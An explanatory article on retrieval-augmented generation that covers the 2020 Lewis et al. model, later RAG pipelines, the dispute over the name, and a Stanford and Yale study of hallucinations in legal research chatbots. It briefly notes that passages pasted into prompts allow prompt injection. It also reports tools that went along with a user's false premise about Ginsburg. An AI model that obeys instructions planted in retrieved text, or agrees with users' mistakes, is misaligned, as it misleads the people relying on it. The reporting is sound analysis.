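# Patrick Lewis and retrieval-augmented generation: how a 2020 research model became a standard industry method, and what its critics say

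## What the 2020 paper built and tested

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds text relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer with that text as part of its input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) coined the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* for one research model. The name now covers almost any product that searches documents and passes the results to a language model.

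A language model is a neural network trained on text. It writes one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until its predictions fit the training text. Pre-training uses large amounts of ordinary text. In one common exercise, the network fills a gap, as in "The ___ is the currency of the UK". Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of a particular task, such as questions with their answers. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once.

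The facts a model learns this way are stored in its weights. In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) pointed out that this makes it hard to tell which facts a network has stored and where, and that storing more facts takes an ever larger network. The weights also stay fixed after training, so if an election brings in a new prime minister, the model keeps naming the old one until someone retrains it. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) still lists costly updates and untraceable sources as the main limitations of such models. The models also hallucinate, meaning that they present false statements as fact, and they give readers no source to check.

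Search can get round this if it matches meanings as well as words. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) give the example of someone asking who the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* is, when the useful passage contains the phrase "the villain Sauron". Keyword search would probably miss that passage. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The question and the passage can therefore have close embeddings even though their key words differ.

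### How the experiment came about

In 2020 Patrick Lewis was a doctoral student at University College London and worked at Facebook AI Research's London lab. He later described the project for an article on the chipmaker Nvidia's blog, Merritt (2023), *What Is Retrieval-Augmented Generation, aka RAG?* By his account, the group was looking for ways to pack more knowledge into a model's weights. Inspired by a paper from Google, the group began to imagine "a trained system that had a retrieval index in the middle of it". Lewis plugged in a promising retriever from another Facebook team, and the first results were unexpectedly good. His supervisor told him to "take the win", because such set-ups seldom work the first time.

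The article does not name the Google paper, but Lewis and his co-authors acknowledged two Google systems, ORQA and REALM, as forerunners. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) used ORQA, the earlier system, to show that a retriever (which finds passages) and a reader (which picks out the answer) could learn together from only questions and their answers, without anyone marking the right passage. This training fails if the retriever starts out choosing passages at random, so they first trained it to pick out the text surrounding a given sentence from a batch of candidates. REALM, by Guu and colleagues, used retrieval during pre-training as well. Both systems answered by copying a stretch of words from a passage.

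Lewis used a retriever called DPR (Dense Passage Retriever), from a paper by Karpukhin and colleagues on which he was fourth author. They had dropped the warm-up exercise and trained DPR directly on pairs of questions and relevant passages. They trained it to score the right passage for each question above the passages for other questions in the same batch, and above one decoy that shared many words with the question but lacked the answer. On Natural Questions, a test set of real Google queries, the top 20 passages from DPR contained the answer 78.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a strong keyword search.

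The 2020 paper added a generator, a component that writes freely instead of copying. This let the same design answer questions in full sentences, compose quiz clues or judge whether a claim was true.

### The model, step by step

The text came from the English Wikipedia of December 2018. Lewis and colleagues followed DPR's preparation, which strips out tables, lists and infoboxes and cuts each article into separate passages of 100 words. This produced 21,015,324 passages. A neural network called BERT turned each passage into an embedding of 768 numbers. The index took about 100 gigabytes of memory, and the team later compressed it to 36.

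When a question arrives, a second BERT with its own weights turns it into an embedding of the same length. The retriever then gives each passage $z$ a weight for the question $x$:

$$p_\eta(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(d(z)^\top q(x)\right)$$

$d(z)$ is the embedding of the passage, and $q(x)$ is the embedding of the question. The expression in brackets is their inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A larger inner product means a better match, and the exponential turns these scores into positive weights. The model uses only the $k$ best passages. In the question-answering tests, $k$ was 15 or 50, depending on the model variant.

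The generator is BART, an existing Facebook language model with about 400 million weights. For each retrieved passage, BART reads the question joined to that passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system then combines the predictions. Because BART processes each passage separately, the fifty passages never have to fit into one context window. In the Facebook AI blog post *Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2020), four of the paper's authors called this method "late fusion".

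There are two ways of combining the predictions, and the authors tested both. RAG-Sequence assumes that one passage lies behind the whole answer. It works out the probability of the complete answer $y$, with its $N$ tokens, under each passage, and only then takes the weighted sum:

$$p_{\text{RAG-Sequence}}(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

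RAG-Token takes the weighted sum afresh at every token:

$$p_{\text{RAG-Token}}(y \mid x) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

Suppose the retriever returns two passages with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and the right answer has two tokens. BART gives these tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the first passage, and 0.2 and 0.8 with the second, so each passage supports a different half of the answer.

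- RAG-Sequence: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.054 + 0.064 = 0.118
- RAG-Token: (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.62 × 0.38 ≈ 0.236

RAG-Token gives the answer twice the probability that RAG-Sequence does because it can use the first passage for the first token and the second passage for the second. RAG-Sequence scores the whole answer with one passage at a time, and the answer gets a low probability with either one.

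Lewis and colleagues show the same thing happening in a real output. They had RAG-Token write a clue about Hemingway in the style of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where the clue states a fact and the contestant names the thing it describes. One retrieved passage mentioned *A Farewell to Arms* and another *The Sun Also Rises*. The clue named both novels, with the weight shifting from one passage to the other as each title began. After the first word of a title, though, the weight spread out again over all the passages. The researchers suspected that BART could finish the titles unaided. When they gave plain BART the opening words, it completed the titles, so the passages had served as a prompt for knowledge already stored in the model's parameters.

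Training used pairs of inputs and correct outputs, with no label for the passage to fetch. Each step nudges the weights so that the correct output becomes more probable. Guu and colleagues had derived what this does to a retriever, and since RAG-Sequence uses the same kind of sum, their result carries over. The push on the score of passage $z$ is

$$r(z) = \left[\frac{p(y \mid z, x)}{p(y \mid x)} - 1\right] p(z \mid x)$$

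A passage moves up if the right answer is more probable with it than on average, and down otherwise. In the example above, the answer has a probability of 0.09 under the first passage, 0.16 under the second and 0.118 overall. This gives −0.14 for the first passage and +0.14 for the second, so the retriever shifts towards the second passage, which began with the lower weight.

This training changes only the question encoder and BART, so only half of the retriever is trained together with the generator. Training moves question embeddings towards those of useful passages, which stay where DPR put them. Changing the passage encoder as well would mean repeatedly recomputing the 21 million passage embeddings. REALM did this every few hundred steps during pre-training, but Lewis and colleagues got strong results without it and left the index fixed, as ORQA had. The retriever started from DPR, which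 had already learned from labelled passages for two of the question sets in the tests.

Joint training could also fail. In early trials on story writing, the retriever began to fetch the same passages regardless of the input, BART learned to ignore them, and the system did no better than BART alone. Lewis and his co-authors suggested that this might be because stories need fewer facts, or because long outputs give the retriever too weak a training signal.

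### Results

The main test was question answering, where an answer counted only if it exactly matched a reference answer. On Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence scored 44.5%. DPR with a reader that copies its answers scored 41.5%, and the best model without retrieval, an 11-billion-weight version of Google's T5, scored 36.6%. The original RAG model had 626 million weights. RAG also set records on two smaller question sets, but DPR scored slightly higher on the usual TriviaQA test set.

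Lewis himself soon complicated these numbers. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked a sample of 1,000 Natural Questions test items by hand and found that about a third had a near-duplicate in the training data. They then split the scores accordingly:

| Natural Questions, % correct | All | Question seen in training | Only the answer seen | Neither seen |
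|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion weights, no retrieval | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| RAG-Sequence | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

On repeated questions, the big model without retrieval beat RAG-Sequence, since memory is enough to answer them. On wholly new questions it scored below 10%, while RAG-Sequence still answered a quarter correctly. That gap is better evidence for retrieval than the headline score, though a quarter is still a low success rate. The record was brief, as the last row shows. Fusion-in-Decoder, which takes in 100 passages at once, had passed 50% by August 2020.

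Lewis and colleagues used a separate set of development questions to test how much of the gain came from training the retriever and the generator together. With the full training, RAG-Sequence scored 44.0% on Natural Questions. It scored 41.2% with DPR frozen, so that only BART learned, and 31.8% with ordinary keyword search in place of DPR. Most of the gain over keyword search therefore came from using DPR at all, and joint training added 2.8 points. DPR had already been trained on Natural Questions, however, which gave it an advantage in this comparison. On FEVER, a task of checking claims against Wikipedia, keyword search did best, perhaps because such claims tend to name their subject.

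To test free writing, Lewis and his colleagues had people compare *Jeopardy!* clues from RAG-Token with clues from BART fine-tuned on the same task but without retrieval. The assessors saw 452 pairs, in random order, and could look facts up on the internet. They judged the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the BART clue more factual in 7.1%. Both were good in 11.7% and both poor in 17.7%, and there was no majority in the rest. In one example of a mistake that is familiar today, BART's clue for *The Divine Comedy* divided the poem into three parts but listed the Purgatorio twice, while RAG-Sequence named all three correctly. The comparison is fair, but BART was a small model even then, so the result does not show how much retrieval would help a much larger one.

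The simplest experiment was probably also the most consequential. Lewis and his colleagues built a second index from the Wikipedia of December 2016 and listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed by December 2018. They then asked the model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index, without changing the model's weights.

| % correct | 2016 index | 2018 index |
|---|---|---|
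| Leaders of 2016 | 70 | 12 |
| Leaders of 2018 | 4 | 68 |

The original RAG model's answers changed with the index, but even with the matching index it got about three in ten of the leaders wrong. Anyone who wanted to update the model could replace its documents without retraining it, which became one of the main selling points of later products that used the RAG name. Guu and colleagues had already given REALM a newer Wikipedia and seen some of its predictions change, but they also reported one that did not. When given a sentence about the prime minister of the United Kingdom to complete, REALM produced "Thatcher" with either version, perhaps because her name is so frequent in Wikipedia.

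### What the authors claimed

Lewis and colleagues claimed only that a firmer grounding in Wikipedia makes the model hallucinate less. A model that repeats its source faithfully also repeats the source's errors, and they warned that Wikipedia, or any other source, "will probably never be entirely factual and completely devoid of bias".

On Natural Questions, the model answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that copies its answers from the passages would score zero there. The paper reported this result as a strength, but it also bears on much of the later trouble with RAG. Some of these answers may have come from hints in the passages and others straight from BART's weights, and the score does not separate the two. The original RAG model was never confined to its sources, because in both formulas a passage only makes tokens more or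 less probable, and no term rules out a statement that the passages do not support.

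## How the name came to mean a product design

Most products sold as RAG today use neither of the 2020 formulas. Developers build them by connecting a ready-made search system, usually one based on embeddings, to a large language model that another company trained. This design is called the RAG pipeline, and it requires no further training.

### One question through a RAG pipeline

Microsoft's sample application *Azure OpenAI and Cognitive Search* lets employees of a fictional company, Contoso Electronics, ask a chatbot about their benefits and internal policies. An employee might ask, "Does my health plan pay for physiotherapy?"

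Before anyone asks a question, software extracts the text of the company's documents and cuts it into passages. Whoever sets up the system decides how long the passages are and where the cuts fall, and a bad cut can separate a rule from its exception. If the handbook grants twelve sessions a year and excludes new staff two paragraphs later, the two statements may end up in different passages. A passage can also lose the heading that gives the year it applies to. The programmer Simon Willison dealt with a similar problem when he built a pipeline over the 3,000 posts on his blog. Willison (2023) explains in *How to implement Q&A against your documentation with GPT3, embeddings and Datasette* that he put each post's date and title in front of its text. This gave the system a better chance of naming the right year when someone asked when he got married.

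An embedding model then embeds each passage, and the software stores the embeddings alongside the text. Willison used an OpenAI model that returns 1,536 numbers for any text, from a single sentence to several thousand words, so a long text gets no more numbers to represent its details than a short one. Comparing one post with all 3,000 embeddings in turn took Willison's database more than 1.3 seconds, while searching with FAISS, a free library from Facebook's AI researchers, took 4.8 milliseconds. Vector databases are finished products that do this kind of search on much larger collections.

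When the employee asks a question, the same model embeds it, and the software fetches the passages with the closest embeddings. A passage close in meaning may still be the wrong one, since last year's health plan and this year's will have almost the same embedding. Many systems therefore add a keyword search, which is good at matching exact names and codes. Many also use a re-ranking model to pick out the most relevant results, according to NVIDIA's *What Is Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)?*. A re-ranker typically reads the question and a passage together, which is slower than comparing two embeddings but more precise, though it cannot recover a passage that the first search missed.

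The software then pastes the best passages into a prompt, followed by the question and an instruction to answer it from the text above. In January 2023 Willison used GPT-3, which had a limit of 4,000 tokens. He took the five best posts, kept 500 tokens free for the answer and cut off the end of each post so that everything fit. If the relevant sentence came late in a long post, GPT-3 never received it.

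Finally, the language model writes its answer, and many products add links to the passages. The model can still fall back on what it learned in training. Willison asked GPT-3 about the big grey box at the top of a utility pole, a subject he had never blogged about, and it answered that the box was probably a transformer. When he asked for unconventional uses of GitHub Actions, a tool for automating programming work, it listed six, including two he had never written about. Instructions in the prompt don't force the model to rely on the passages, so a pipeline, like the original RAG model, can draw on information outside its sources. Willison also pointed out that pasting passages into the prompt creates a security problem, which engineers call prompt injection, because a passage may contain text that the model treats as an instruction.

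### What the pipeline kept and what it dropped

| | Original RAG model | Typical RAG pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Question encoder and generator learn together | None; the parts come ready-made |
| Use of passages | Generator reads each one separately, then a weighted sum combines the predictions | All selected passages go into one prompt |
| Generator | BART, about 400 million weights, fine-tuned for each task | Large general-purpose model |
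| Documents | Wikipedia of December 2018 | Often private or frequently changing documents |

Most developers in 2023 could not have copied the original model. Joint training changes the generator's weights, and OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 and its successors to itself. Outside developers reached these models through an interface that takes in text and returns text, but the weighted sum also needs the probability of every possible next token. The company Contextual AI ran into this limit in its own tests. Its *Introducing RAG 2.0* gives no score for GPT-4 on two of the benchmarks because they require the model's raw token scores, which OpenAI did not provide.

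A single prompt also takes less compute. The weighted sum requires a separate run of the generator for every passage, which is manageable with BART but demanding with a model hundreds of times its size. Putting the passages in one prompt lets the model use them together. In the health-plan example, it can connect the twelve sessions with the exclusion of new staff even if the two statements come from different passages.

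The pipeline did keep the ability to update answers by changing the index without retraining the model, which Lewis and colleagues had shown with their two Wikipedia indexes. A company can embed its revised handbook and get answers from it the same day. This matters more for private documents than it did for Wikipedia, because public models will not have been trained on them.

Descriptions of the method also changed. Lewis and his co-authors had called RAG "a general-purpose fine-tuning recipe". Three years later, Merritt quoted the phrase on NVIDIA's blog, but his explanation left out the fine-tuning. He said that nearly any language model can use RAG to connect with practically any outside source.

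### How the design spread

Facebook released the code on 28 September 2020 as part of Transformers, Hugging Face's popular open-source library. Facebook AI promised that researchers and engineers could deploy RAG "with just five lines of code". Those lines loaded the original RAG model, with an indexed knowledge source from a companion library. Merritt repeated the figure in 2023 to show how easy RAG is, but by then most developers were building something other than the original model.

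Interest surged after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT's training data stopped at September 2021, and Virtualization Review (2023) called this cutoff an obstacle for businesses, which wanted answers from current data and from their own internal systems. Many developers solved the problem without knowing about the 2020 paper. Willison called his method the "semantic search answers pattern". He learned only after publishing his post that it already had a name, and that OpenAI had described the same technique in a notebook for programmers.

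Toolkits and databases grew quickly in the same months. LangChain, an open-source toolkit for connecting language models to documents and other software, was first released on 24 October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. When its makers announced $10 million in funding in April 2023, it offered more than ten ways to split text into passages and connections to more than ten vector databases (LangChain, 2023). Pinecone had been selling a vector database since 2021. Gyasi (2023) reported that investors valued the company at $168 million in February 2022 and at $750 million in April 2023, after it had added 1,400 paying clients in one quarter. VentureBeat (2023) credited ChatGPT with Pinecone's rise.

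On 23 March 2023, OpenAI also released free code for searching a user's own files from within ChatGPT. Developers could choose among six vector databases, including Pinecone's. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) named data authorization and privacy as the main risk, since anything a developer puts in the database can appear in a user's chat.

LangChain, Pinecone and OpenAI were selling or giving away parts of a RAG pipeline that spring, but none of them used the term in these announcements. Pinecone advertised "long-term memory for AI" instead. Microsoft used the name, calling its Contoso sample an example of the "Retrieval Augmented Generation pattern". In July 2023 the pattern was still "emerging", according to the notice EricStarker (2023) posted for a Microsoft question-and-answer session. On one of its product pages, Microsoft defined RAG as "a fusion of Azure Cognitive Search and Azure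 OpenAI Service", two of its own products. Embeddings were optional at first, and Microsoft's engineers added vector search to the sample after publishing it, according to the company's *Azure Cognitive Search AMA summary July 25 2023* (2023).

By late 2023 the name had caught on. Merritt listed AWS, IBM, Glean, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Oracle and Pinecone as companies adopting RAG. Most of them, including NVIDIA, which published the list, sell products for building RAG systems, so the list is better evidence of what suppliers were offering than of what customers were using. In September 2024, TIME's *Patrick Lewis* (2024) described a technique "sweeping through Silicon Valley". Fortune (2025) reported that LangChain had raised another $125 million and was now worth at least $1 billion. These figures are a poor measure of how many people use RAG, because LangChain also sells tools for other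 kinds of AI software.

The paper seems to have contributed less to this spread than its fame suggests. It named the method and showed publicly that changing a model's documents can change its answers. ChatGPT created the demand, and short context windows meant developers had to select passages, because a company handbook would not fit into 4,000 tokens. Vendors then used one name for products that had gone by several. Willison arrived at the same design without the paper, so it would probably have spread under another name. Facebook's wider research programme may deserve more credit than the paper alone, because it also produced DPR and FAISS, the library that made Willison's search fast.

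### The dispute over the label

Lewis has apologised for the acronym. He told Merritt that the team "would have put more thought into the name" if they had known how widely people would use it. They had always planned to find something nicer, but when it was time to write the paper, "no one had a better idea".

A more serious complaint is that the name now covers too much. In the narrow sense, RAG is the jointly trained model of 2020. In everyday engineering, it usually means the pipeline. In the broad sense, it covers any system in which a language model answers using text that it or other software has searched for. Rijo (2026) uses the broad sense in *Explaining retrieval-augmented generation*, where RAG means making a model fetch documents before it answers. This range of meanings becomes a problem when someone uses evidence about one kind of RAG to support claims about another. For instance,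 the 2020 comparison of *Jeopardy!* clues does not show that a chatbot with a company's files pasted into its prompt will make fewer errors.

Douwe Kiela, the last-named author of the 2020 paper, made this criticism most sharply. In a September 2024 interview with Krietzberg in *Contextual AI*, he said the paper's idea was that you can "train the retriever and the generator at the same time". He complained that most people were using an "easy, naive" version made of separately trained parts. Kiela compared the two components to halves of a brain that have never been in contact, and found it "kind of miraculous that it even works". His company calls such a system a "Frankenstein's monster", in which each part works by itself but errors cascade from one to the next. For example, if the retriever fetches last year's health plan, the generator will give an outdated answer even if it works perfectly.

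Kiela was selling an alternative through Contextual AI, the company he had co-founded in 2023. Its product, "RAG 2.0", trains the retriever and the language model as one system. Contextual AI reported that its models beat pipelines built on GPT-4 and on the best open models in tests of question answering, faithfulness to sources and up-to-date knowledge. The company ran this comparison itself, although it said it had put considerable effort into making the rival pipelines strong.

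Kiela's complaint is historically accurate, since "RAG 2.0" is closer to the original RAG model than the pipelines it was meant to replace are. The 2020 results give the engineering argument less support, because joint training added only 2.8 points on Natural Questions. A developer who gave up those points to use a much more capable language model may well have gotten better results.

In May 2026 Google DeepMind hired Kiela and more than 20 of Contextual AI's researchers and licensed its technology. Babu and Cai (2026), in *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says*, put the price at $80 million to $90 million, and Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) put it at roughly $100 million. Contextual AI had raised $80 million in 2024 alone, so this was not a great result for its investors, but the price of a hiring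 deal does not show whether joint training works better. Kiela's emphasis has also widened. According to AI Engineer's profile *Douwe Kiela*, he holds that document processing, security and fit with people's daily work, along with retrieval, help decide whether a product is useful.

The broad name has a reasonable defence. In *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques*, Igbekele and Daramola (2026) used eleven dimensions to describe how the techniques in 40 papers on RAG differ. Their framework lists end-to-end training as only one of four common ways to combine retrieval with generation. Yet virtually all the papers treat a retriever and a generator as the basic components. All systems with these parts can fail if the retriever misses the right text or the generator departs from it. A common name helps engineers share what they learn about both problems, as long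 as anyone who reports that "RAG" works also describes the system they tested.

### Lewis on citations and evaluation

Twelve people wrote the 2020 RAG paper, though Lewis is often presented as the method's inventor. He credits Ethan Perez and Kiela with major contributions. Vladimir Karpukhin, the lead author of DPR, was also on the team, and the software engineer Aleksandra Piktus co-signed the code release. In an interview published by the data company Snowflake, Kiela said he led the research team. That is consistent with Lewis being first author and Kiela last, since in this field the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it.

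Lewis joined Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, in 2022. He was a research scientist there when he appeared on Machine Learning Street Talk's *#100 Dr. PATRICK LEWIS (co:here)* (2023), was leading a RAG team by November 2023, and was director of machine learning by September 2024. TIME describes his work there as building systems that cite their external sources, so that people can check the output more easily. He told the magazine he hoped for a world "with footnotes that you can investigate if you want". He already had an interest in verifiable sources, as the bibliography *Patrick S. H. Lewis* includes a 2023 journal article called *Improving Wikipedia verifiability with AI*.

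In *Patrick Lewis on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2023), an episode of vector database company Weaviate's podcast, Lewis traced the idea to the question-answering service Ask Jeeves and to IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson. He also discussed a privacy problem in systems that search private and public sources together. For example, if someone asks, "Who is the father of our new CEO?", the system looks up the CEO's name in a confidential file and then sends it to a public search engine. Keeping the documents on the company's own computers does not prevent this leak, because the name is in the query.

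Evaluation was a main topic of Machine Learning Street Talk's *Patrick Lewis (Cohere)* (2024), an interview made in partnership with his employer. Lewis and his host also discussed how to balance faithfulness with fluency. A faithful answer includes only what the sources support, which can make it stiff or incomplete. A model that writes more smoothly may add plausible details to fill the gaps. Exact-match scoring, which the 2020 tests used for short answers, can't measure this balance. A paragraph with citations needs at least two checks, one for whether each statement is true and one for whether the linked passage supports it. In the health-plan example, the chatbot could be right that the plan covers physiotherapy and still link to a page about dental care.

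## Why answers with sources can still be wrong

Companies that sell legal research tools made some of the boldest promises about RAG. LexisNexis launched its chatbot Lexis+ AI in October 2023 and advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext said that year that its legal assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival research service Westlaw, bought Casetext. In February 2024 Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, said in a podcast interview that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". He added that his team did not often see a made-up case name or statute, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024).

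None of the companies published data to support their claims. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). The six researchers, most at Stanford and one at Yale, released a preprint in May 2024 and the final version in a law journal the following year.

### The Stanford and Yale test

The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions afterwards to suit a result. Eighty were general legal research questions, some from bar exam practice papers. Another 70 depended on a particular place or time, such as a rule a court had recently changed. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistake for the tool to spot. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on someone's solar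 panels.

They put the questions to Lexis+ AI and to two Thomson Reuters products. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and articles by the company's lawyers. The researchers also put the questions to GPT-4 without retrieval. Because Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, comparing the two gives a useful but rough measure of what retrieval adds.

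People with legal training scored every answer by hand. A fourth scorer, who had not seen the first three scorers' labels, scored a sample of 48 answers and agreed with them 85.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good for such difficult material, but about one label in seven still depended on who did the scoring.

The scorers asked whether an answer was correct and, if it was, whether its sources supported it. They called a correct answer misgrounded if it cited a source that did not support it or did not apply. The paper illustrates the labels with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

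| Answer | Case cited | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Yes | None | Incomplete |
| Yes | *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Hallucinated (misgrounded) |
| No | Any or none | Hallucinated (incorrect) |
| The tool declines to answer | None | Incomplete |

This definition of hallucination is much broader than what the companies seem to have had in mind. Dahn was talking mainly about invented cases and statutes. LexisNexis explained that "linked" meant a user could click through to the source. Magesh and colleagues replied that, by that standard, a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* after every question and still be free of hallucinations. Their definition is more useful to a lawyer because looking up an invented case is enough to reveal that it doesn't exist, while someone has to read a real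 case to discover that it holds the opposite of what the answer claims.

| % of questions | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which supports the claim that retrieval helps, at least for these questions. But a tool can lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer, as Ask Practical Law AI did with most of the questions. When incomplete answers are excluded, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and 46% of Practical Law's. By this measure, neither Thomson Reuters tool was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

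Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and Magesh and colleagues pointed out that a longer answer has more chances to include a false statement. By a rough calculation, if Lexis+ AI kept the same error rate per word but wrote answers as long as Westlaw's, the share of its answers with errors would rise from 21% to $1 - 0.79^{350/219}$, or about 31%. Length would then explain less than half of the gap between the two.

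### Where the errors enter

Each tool displays the documents it retrieved, so the researchers could compare them with the answer and infer what had probably gone wrong. They could not see exactly which passages the language model received.

Researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 case with a real citation, but Judge Brinkema wrote that opinion. The search probably chose it because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the word "judge" appears nine times in about 900 words, which would place its embedding close to that of the question. A search for the closest passages returns something even when the right document does not exist. The language model should then have rejected the case as unrelated to Wilgarten, but it did not. Its next sentence referred to "Judge Ellis's decision", which contradicted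 its claim that Wilgarten was the judge. The opinion was not notable either, since only one case outside its own history had cited it.

Poor retrieval also affected ordinary questions. Lexis+ AI answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, using a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that sounds similar. When given a bar exam question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on negligence law. The tool would have had to do part of the legal analysis before it could search for the right material.

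In other cases the passage was on the right subject but no longer applied. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars without a warrant as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned the rule, in support. *Lopez* and the earlier decision discuss the same issue in much the same words, so their embeddings can't show which one is in force. Magesh and colleagues noted that evaluations of general-purpose RAG often assume that every document in the collection is true and applicable, and that assumption fails in law.

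The tools also misread passages that were relevant. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised the full intellectual property rights of players in the online world *Second Life*. The cited passage describes an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs *Second Life*, and the court took no such position. In another answer, the tool wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

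The researchers counted how often each cause contributed to a hallucinated answer. An answer could have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100:

| % of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47 | 20 | 34 |
| Source does not apply | 38 | 23 | 34 |
| Reasoning error | 28 | 61 | 49 |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6 | 0 | 3 |

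Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, whose model often had useful documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them. These percentages are based on small counts, though, since 17% of 202 questions is about 34 answers.

The last row is more encouraging, because Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and GPT-4 often corrected the mistakes planted in the main test's questions. Still, chatbots tend to agree with their users, and in a trial run Ask Practical Law AI accepted a false suggestion that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) adds that the tool attributed this dissent to her views on international copyright.

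Different errors need different fixes. Magesh and colleagues suggested expanding the query before the search, storing better information about each case's holding and its place among the precedents, and training the retriever and generator together. Kiela has also argued for joint training, but a jointly trained system would still treat a rule overturned last week as valid unless it also had a record of the change.

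### When the citation is not where the answer came from

A reader who opens the source can catch a wrong answer or a wrong citation. It is much harder to tell when the cited source supports the statement but the model never used that source. For example, a model might write a true sentence from what it learned in training, and the software might then look for a document that supports it.

Some of Westlaw's answers suggest a process of this kind. The researchers repeatedly saw the tool state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that it wrote the text first and added citations afterward, leaving out any case that Westlaw's checking service had marked with a red flag. One answer about the powers of courts included an exception from a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. The decision appeared only in the search results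 below the answer. If the researchers are right about the cause, a filter meant to keep out bad citations removed the reader's best clue that the statement was false. They inferred this from the output, however, and Thomson Reuters has published few details of how the tool works.

The study's scoring does not detect when a model cites a valid source it never used, and for many purposes it doesn't need to. A lawyer who wants support for a true statement can use the citation even if the model didn't get the statement from that source. Whether the model used the document matters when someone replaces it, because an answer that comes from the model's weights will stay the same.

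### What the companies replied

Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. The original preprint covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which the company said was not meant for research into cases and statutes. This was a fair criticism of the comparison with Lexis+ AI, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' three requests for access to Westlaw's tool, the one it now recommended. It gave them access after the preprint came out. Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, although it also gave twice as many accurate answers.

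Dahn responded to the new results in a statement for Thomson Reuters. He wrote that the company's internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", and that the study included types of question that customers rarely or never asked. In the company's tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company did not publish the questions or answers.

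Both sets of figures could be right. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and said that their rates were not estimates of how often the tools fail in everyday use. They were testing the companies' claim that RAG had solved the problem, and hard questions are reasonable for that purpose. The tools also hallucinated on general research questions, including those from the bar exam, so the odder questions can't explain the whole result. An accuracy of 90% would still mean that about one answer in ten contained an error, which is hard to reconcile with "nearly zero" unless the phrase covers only invented cases.

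LexisNexis said its own data indicated a much lower rate of hallucination. It told Legal Dive that it had released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024 that addressed many of the problems. The researchers had finished testing the old version on 22 April and acknowledged that their results did not apply to the new one. When LexisNexis released the new version, it said it was promising "not perfection", but repeated that all linked citations were free of hallucinations.

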